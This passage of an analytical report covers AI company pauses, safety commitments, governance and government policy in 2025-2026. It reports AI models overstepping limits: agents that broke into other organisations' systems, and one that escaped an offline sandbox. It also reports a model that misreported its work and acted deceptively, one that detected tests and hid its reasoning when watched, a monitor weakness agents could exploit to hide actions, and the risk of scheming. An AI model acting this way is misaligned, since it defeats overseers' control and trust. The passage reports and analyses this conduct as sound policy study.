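The employees also weren't defying their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its language. A chief executive who refused to slow down alone would make the same argument about competitive pressure as the employees did. Someone who signed could support a rule for all companies while opposing any delay to their own company's next model.

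Even with this backing from management, nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 267 anonymous entries out of 1,134. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention.

The statement could still make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's assurance game, companies keep racing partly because each expects the others to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, another signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works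 only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### Resignations

An employee who resigns in protest can warn the public and discourage others from joining. Jacob Coxon did both after leaving Anthropic in September 2026. On the day of the company's stock market debut, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in the preceding months.

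Anthropic disclosed the delay to pretraining more than three weeks before the protest, so the protest cannot have caused it. Coxon's resignation came early enough to have had some influence, but there is no evidence that it did.

Resignations can also make a race worse. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, at least partly over safety, and built one of its strongest competitors. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In Gan's model, adding a competitor raises the danger. Resignations also deprive the old employer of people who would have argued for caution. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had come second to new products, and then joined Anthropic.

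Leaving an AI company can be expensive for employees. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox revealed it.

### Who can order a delay

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, looked for somebody who could make Anthropic postpone its next training run against its managers' wishes. The essay dismisses the company's own safety policy, its customers, the firms that supply its computing power and its public shareholders. That leaves the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission.

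The law gives Anthropic's directors plenty of freedom to choose safety. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of an ordinary company can defend a delay as good for long-run profits, but Anthropic's can also defend one that never raises profits. The company warned in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

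But the law does not force them to put safety first. Directors decide how much weight to give each interest, and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, even if members of the public think the company is endangering them.

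Anthropic divides control among five kinds of shares:

| Share class | Held by | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders together | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
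| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To impose a delay, the trustees would need directors willing to order Amodei to wait and to dismiss him if he refused. They would have to persuade the directors they elect or replace them. The founders could resist, because according to Mowshowitz, they and the employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together.

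The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a falling share price should not worry them. It is less clear whether they would recognise a dangerous training run. Mowshowitz sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Neil Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust, and that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. The founders are well protected from investors who want to go faster, but it would be hard for anyone to make them slow down.

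OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger powers on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors who decide on safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the company's safety framework would allow it.

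Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the foundation owned about a quarter of the business after the restructuring, so a costly delay would also reduce the foundation's wealth. Most of its directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tested its formal power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to do so because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

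Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the board's decision to dismiss Altman shortly before the public did. It could not overrule the board, but within three days it offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

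Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had not ordered a delay, although the crisis is often described as a defeat of safety by profit. A law firm that investigated for the company's new board concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, safety was part of the problem, because the board could not supervise those processes without accurate information.

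The directors also gave employees very little explanation. A board might keep much more of its staff if it published evidence that a particular model was dangerous and asked for three more months to work on it. Employees who would follow a dismissed chief executive to another company might not leave over a postponed training run.

OpenAI's board lost because the company's main assets were people who could quit, and a rich partner was ready to hire them. Anthropic's Trust would face the same danger if it tried to replace Amodei against the wishes of his co-founders and staff. The Trust would be in a much stronger position if Amodei wanted a delay and investors objected, since the founders, the Trust and probably many employees would be on the same side.

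## What AI companies have promised and what they have given up

The people who run the leading AI companies have said when they would slow down, stop or help a competitor. They have since weakened several of these promises. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons, which AI companies had almost never done before.

### Promises to stop or step aside

In 2018, OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in a statement of principles called its Charter. The company feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

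Under the break-even rule, this promise makes sense if the rival is about as careful as OpenAI, because it then matters little which one wins. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, which may already meet the Charter's two-year condition if that forecast is right.

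Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. According to Infobae, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Each level requires stronger safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place. The promise was unilateral, but Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI.

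OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Models that reach the "Critical" threshold also require safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

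### Exceptions for careless rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out these conditions.

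Anthropic added a similar exception to its policy in October 2024, along with a promise to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The companies argue that one developer's safeguards achieve little if another developer has none. This is fairly convincing for misuse. If criminals can already plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, blocking them from using OpenAI's stops very few attacks. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control, because OpenAI's safeguards would still reduce the risk from its own AI even if a rival's AI were badly aligned. If two AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A company that made its own system safe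 would cut this to 10%.

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair if a single holdout would release Anthropic from its promise. Even so, by making the pledge Anthropic told rivals and governments that it would accept a common rule, which they could not otherwise have assumed.

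### Why cheap promises are hard to keep

Anthropic had no ASL-3 model when it promised in 2023 to pause, so it gave up nothing at the time. The promise could still win it the trust of recruits, customers and lawmakers. The company has to give something up later, when it has a powerful new model and its rivals are close behind.

Suppose a company gains goodwill worth 10 by promising to pause, and there is a 20% chance it will one day have to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It would lose 100 by pausing, or 30 in trust by breaking its word. A company that intends to keep the promise expects to lose 10 by making it (10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10), while a company that intends to break it expects to gain 4 (10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4). The promise is therefore most attractive to companies that don't mean it. Even a sincere company will be tempted to break the promise when the time comes, because it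 would lose 70 less than by pausing.

A company that cares about safety will lose less than this by pausing, but competition increases the loss. The law could raise the penalty for breaking promises, but so far it has raised it only slightly. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and a different one "for real".

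Anthropic dropped one of its promises just as it came due. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what to look for next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 in the way it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had redefined the levels as sets of safety measures. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these were general, and the policy lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that the company had also promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up copy of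 the policy, linked from its website.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leadership believes both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the finding that a leader's restraint usually achieves more than a follower's. But Anthropic's leadership can release the company from this promise by concluding that a rival has caught up.

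Companies can revise a safety promise to improve it, not just to escape it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests in practice and improves. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature standards, and that if companies had to justify every commitment rigorously before making it, they would have none during the years when AI was advancing fastest. He would like critics to ask instead how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the main open questions and eventually answer them.

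Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because of competition, though it knew it had competitors when it wrote the policy in 2023. Nobody had seen an ASL-3 model then, so it would be unreasonable to hold Anthropic to every detail of the policy, but the pause commitment was not a technical detail.

### Anthropic's delayed releases

Anthropic gave up very little by spending a week on extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, although Amodei described the decision as "painful" because of market pressure. The account comes from people inside the company, and outsiders can't check how close the model was to release. The model passed the tests, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to withhold a finished product for months while rivals released theirs.

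Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. As a result, it lost months of wider sales and gave other developers time to catch up. In April it gave selected organisations a preview version so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had access to similar AI. Amodei's estimate that the delay used up a large part of a lead of several months is plausible, but only Anthropic knows when the model was ready and how far ahead it was. Tech Trenches notes that he made the claim in October, months after the delay ended.

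Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. It was short of computing power in 2026, and serving a very large model to everyone would have needed a lot more. The government also caused some of the lost time, because its export controls forced Anthropic to shut off access to Mythos 5 soon after the June release.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times in 2026, but news reports often treat these stoppages as a single event. Most of them affected *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

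| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, after checking each kind of work |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| From 7 August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | As it moved the work to more secure systems |
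| On hold on 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | No date given in August |
| From 20 September | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

The July and August dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so some readers thought the pause began that day.

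The September pause is harder to date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that caused it to 2 September, probably a misprint for 20 September, the date in OpenAI's own report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts 11 days from 20 September to 1 October. But OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and "subsequently" decided to stop the rest, according to its statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It announced that decision on 25 September, so the full pause lasted between six and 11 days.

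The July pause is weak evidence that OpenAI will give up ground in the race for the sake of safety. It followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Any company in that position would have had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its security.

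OpenAI's decision of 7 August is better evidence. In early tests of Astra, then unreleased, the company found that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. Its framework required safeguards during development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI said Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company had promised the safeguards in 2025, when it had no such model, and it accepted a delay to keep that promise.

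How much OpenAI gave up is hard to measure. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a demand that continues after a pause ends. But the August announcement concerned reinforcement learning, not pretraining, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) writes that Sam Altman said in August that the company still expected to launch a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

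Liu also collected doubts about OpenAI's motives. Some commentators called the pause marketing. Others suspected that safety could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell which of the two caused a pause. OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion. A company under such pressure has more reason to hide a disappointing result, but also more to lose from a real pause.

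Outsiders have since checked some of OpenAI's safeguards. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

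The September incident also shows that two weeks had not been enough. An agent doing a search exercise without internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

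### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests the model went beyond the tasks users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off: the company had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but persistence is dangerous in a model that ignores limits.

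OpenAI gave up a finished product and a planned launch date. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the decision the day before the company's annual conference for software developers, where a new model would have been an obvious attraction. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it might have withheld the new model even if it cared only about sales, because customers also dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

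Altman promised in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the field agreed on shared safety standards, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The company kept that promise at least twice within six weeks, when it withheld the model and when it began the September pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

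### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

WPXI reported that Amodei said Anthropic delayed for at least six weeks because it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay. The company had already dropped its promise to pause, so no rule clearly required it to do so.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can easily tell when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the planned start in November, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to explain a missed date. It could still have expected to miss the date for another reason, such as a chip shortage.

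Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause could cost it more revenue than the training delay, at least at first, because a model that has not begun pretraining would not have gone on sale for months anyway.

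In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Their median estimate was that it postpones dangerous AI capabilities worldwide by two to three days, or roughly 6% of its length.

Such a small effect is plausible because pretraining is only one source of progress. Anthropic's researchers can improve the models they already have, and other companies keep training theirs. If one of those companies was going to reach dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's schedule has little effect on when that happens.

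Anthropic's six-week delay gives the rest of the world far less than six extra weeks to prepare, but it may still be worthwhile. Anthropic is using the time to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment, which could make it safer. The company is giving up some of its chance of winning the AI race to make its AI safer if it does win.

Anthropic has also required itself to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

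Suppose Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every seven weeks, about the gap between its September and November releases. The newest model would then be unavailable for capability research 29% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the newest one's improvements over it. A 60-day wait would be longer than the gap between models, so capability research would always be at least one model behind.

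Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and much research on making models reliable also makes them more useful. An outsider with access to the company's systems could check how it classifies research. Amodei writes that independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, but Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and can end it.

### What Google gained

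Google made four Gemini 4 releases while OpenAI went without the release it had planned for October and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run. In September Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reported.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint probably helped Google sell these models. A customer looking for the best new model in October had one fewer to choose from, and the last Gemini 4 model was strong at coding, an important market for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the restraint did not lead Google to develop the models. Developing a frontier model takes months, so Google must have done most of the work before OpenAI's September pause.

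In 2027, when Anthropic's postponed model would otherwise have gone on sale, Google may gain more from the delay. Other events will have affected the race by then, so it will be hard to tell how much of any change in the companies' positions came from the six-week delay. Companies therefore can't learn much from one another's experience about how far a delay sets them back, and a chief executive who fears that a delay would be disastrous will find little evidence that it wouldn't be.

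### Safety work that companies cut short

Companies have also shortened safety work to release models sooner. The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before a launch date that managers had already set. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Greater efficiency could explain some of the change, but it would not help with dangers that take people a long time to discover.

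Safety research can lose out too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. OpenAI gave up little by making the promise when the team was small, but keeping it would have meant taking chips away from products and new models.

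The release of GPT-6 Astra is more troubling, because it came after OpenAI had slowed down to make the model safer. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that about half the time Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to normal use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

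OpenAI had spent its extra time mainly on problems it knew how to work on, such as isolating its computers and extending its monitoring. A few more weeks of the same tests would not have shown how Astra behaves when it believes nobody is watching. To find out, the company might have had to wait for new methods, without knowing how long they would take.

### Whether companies will stop without proof of safety

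Ryan Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that AI companies would probably not wait for a high-assurance safety case. A *safety case* is a structured, auditable argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a *high-assurance* one must show that the risk is very low. Greenblatt suggests a limit of about 0.25% for the chance that a company's AI causes an existential catastrophe over the company's whole lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms the best human experts.

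One obstacle is theft. A company can't promise that its AI will be used safely if a foreign government can steal it, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could protect its models against the most capable states within four years without crippling its own research. The other is *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence against scheming, because a scheming AI would also behave well in tests.

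In Greenblatt's optimistic example, all the available evidence turns out well and reduces the estimated chance of scheming to 3%. The company would still need to lower the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It could try to show that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent even a scheming AI from doing harm. But Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company that has to stay competitive couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction this way.

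AI could speed up the safety research. If a company had one year with AI that tripled the pace of research and another with AI that multiplied it by ten, it would gain 11 extra years of research. Greenblatt halves this to roughly six to allow for delays in putting the AI to use. Most of the gain comes from the more powerful AI, but the company would first need to know that this AI was not sabotaging the research.

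He therefore expects that a company that insisted on a high-assurance case would have to stop for many years and would drop out of the race. He also thinks a relatively careful company often shouldn't stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from the others. Its leaders will probably agree, since they trust themselves more than he does, and so will the leaders of less careful companies. Greenblatt doubts that companies would pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year. He thinks some would if they put the risk above 50%.

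The best reply to him is what happened at OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run in which its agent reached the internet. The case assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company stopped all training of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system. The safety case was far from high-assurance, but OpenAI treated the lack of a sound case as a reason to stop. On Karnofsky's view of early commitments, companies could start with rough safety cases like this one and make them stricter as they learn.

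Greenblatt also thought a longer pause was less likely because few AI companies had publicly said that slowing down for safety might ever be good. Amodei, Altman and Pachocki have all since said that it might be. By his reasoning, their statements should make a longer pause somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2025.

But OpenAI could find and repair the fault in its network within 11 days, and it has no comparable repair for a model that may be scheming. Greenblatt had always expected companies to accept short delays, and every training pause of known length that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced lasted a few weeks at most.

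He also suggests that a company could show it means to stop by publishing the conditions under which it would do so and asking its employees to hold it to them. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, though, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic also decides what "satisfied" means.

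## Why governments race and when they hold back

A government can make all the developers in its country slow down at once, which no company can do. Those developers could then lose ground only to foreign ones. By most estimates, the American companies' closest foreign competitors are in China and at least seven months behind.

Under the break-even rule, a country with a large lead can justify a delay with a much smaller improvement in its AI's chance of a good outcome. In the earlier example, a company level with its closest rival should accept a two-month delay only if the delay raises that chance from 70% to at least 90%. For a country nine months ahead, with the same uncertainty about the finish, raising it to 70.2% is enough. Even if the uncertainty is twice as large and the government sees no value in a world where China wins, the delay has to raise the chance only to about 74%.

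A short delay would therefore only slightly reduce the United States' chance of winning. But governments could lose other things by delaying, and they may not believe that a delay would make AI any safer.

### What governments have to lose

A company that loses the AI race may go bankrupt or find a buyer, while a government fears that a stronger state could attack it or threaten it into submission. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration treated winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In September 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

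National prestige can become a leader's personal prestige. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. This gives him a reason to dislike delays even if he expects America to win anyway. His term ends in January 2029, and a slowdown could reduce growth before then. Much of the benefit would be avoiding a disaster, and presidents get little credit for disasters that don't happen.

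Governments also care about the whole economy, and slowing every AI company hurts it more than slowing one. Customers and investors can leave one slow company for another, but not if the whole industry slows. Because so much of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, a broad fall in AI shares would hurt pensions, tax receipts and the president's popularity. According to Frudd, Trump said in November that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

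Voters can push a government to race or to hold back. They would blame it for an economic slump, but also for an AI disaster it had done nothing to prevent.

### "Whoever wins super intelligence wins"

Trump made this remark on 29 September 2026 and added that there would probably be no second place, the news agency IANS reported. On the same day he ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so in his usage the phrase covers all AI, not necessarily AI far more capable than any human. He still described a race in which the winner takes everything, and a government that believes this has the most reason to refuse to hold back.

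He also thinks the United States is far ahead. According to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, he told reporters around the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month that America would not slow down, because doing so would weaken its advantage over China. He also said that a country so far in front does not share its technology. Refusing to share makes sense for a leader who only wants to win, but such a large lead makes it harder to justify refusing any delay.

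A better explanation for his refusal appears in the same report, which says Trump dismissed warnings that AI could take control, calling them another hoax. If he believes that, he would expect caution to do nothing to improve the outcome, and would see no reason to give up even a tiny advantage for it. His refusal would then depend at least as much on what he believes about the danger as on what he believes about China.

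Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, argues that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. His premise is too broad, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Staying ahead of Chinese attackers would not prevent accidents at the leading American companies.

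### Early access and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration has nevertheless intervened in the AI industry several times. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for examining new models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

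The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A model that hid its aims or helped people make biological weapons would not qualify on those grounds. The order also rules out using the framework to require a licence for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the government had in practice created the licensing system that its own order disclaimed.

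The withdrawal shows that a government can call AI a race and still take its own country's best models off the market. It is weaker evidence that the government would give up ground to China, because export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners. Anthropic lost customers because two models were off sale for 19 days, but Chinese companies also had less to copy. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute, so hostility to the company may also have made the decision easier.

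Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration met the leading developers in August to settle how it would handle frontier models, but kept the rules private, which smaller AI companies resented. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to release the rules, arguing that Congress needed to see them before writing its own. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the government is screening for danger or bargaining with companies one at a time. It also means that China can't see what restraint, if any, the United States has accepted.

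### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The text of the Accord fits on one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

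1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
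4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense" to write these steps into law.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no auditor, so each company can choose its own, and it prescribes no method of testing. The Accord does not limit the size of training runs, the speed of capability research or release dates.

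The fourth layer could still slow a company down in practice. If an auditor reported that a training run's monitoring did not work, a diligent board committee might have to stop the run until the company fixed it. OpenAI had begun its September pause for a similar reason, days before it signed anything. The most cautious company behaviour of the month therefore went well beyond what the Accord required.

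The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit, Basu reported. Both descriptions are accurate, but Amodei wants a law that slows development, while Sacks's remark suggests that companies can handle safety without one. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

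None of the three measures gave up much national advantage. Early access and audits don't stop a company from training its next model, and the government gets a first look at tools that could help it defend its own networks. Under Gan's model, the Accord would lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race. The administration has been willing to restrict what American companies release, especially when it sees an immediate security threat, but it has not restricted how fast they develop AI.

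### What Beijing has said

Amodei and Pachocki published their calls for a slower pace in September 2026, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. Several accounts of the Chinese position followed, some from Trump.

| When | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the September summit | Trump | He wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and "that is China's position also" |
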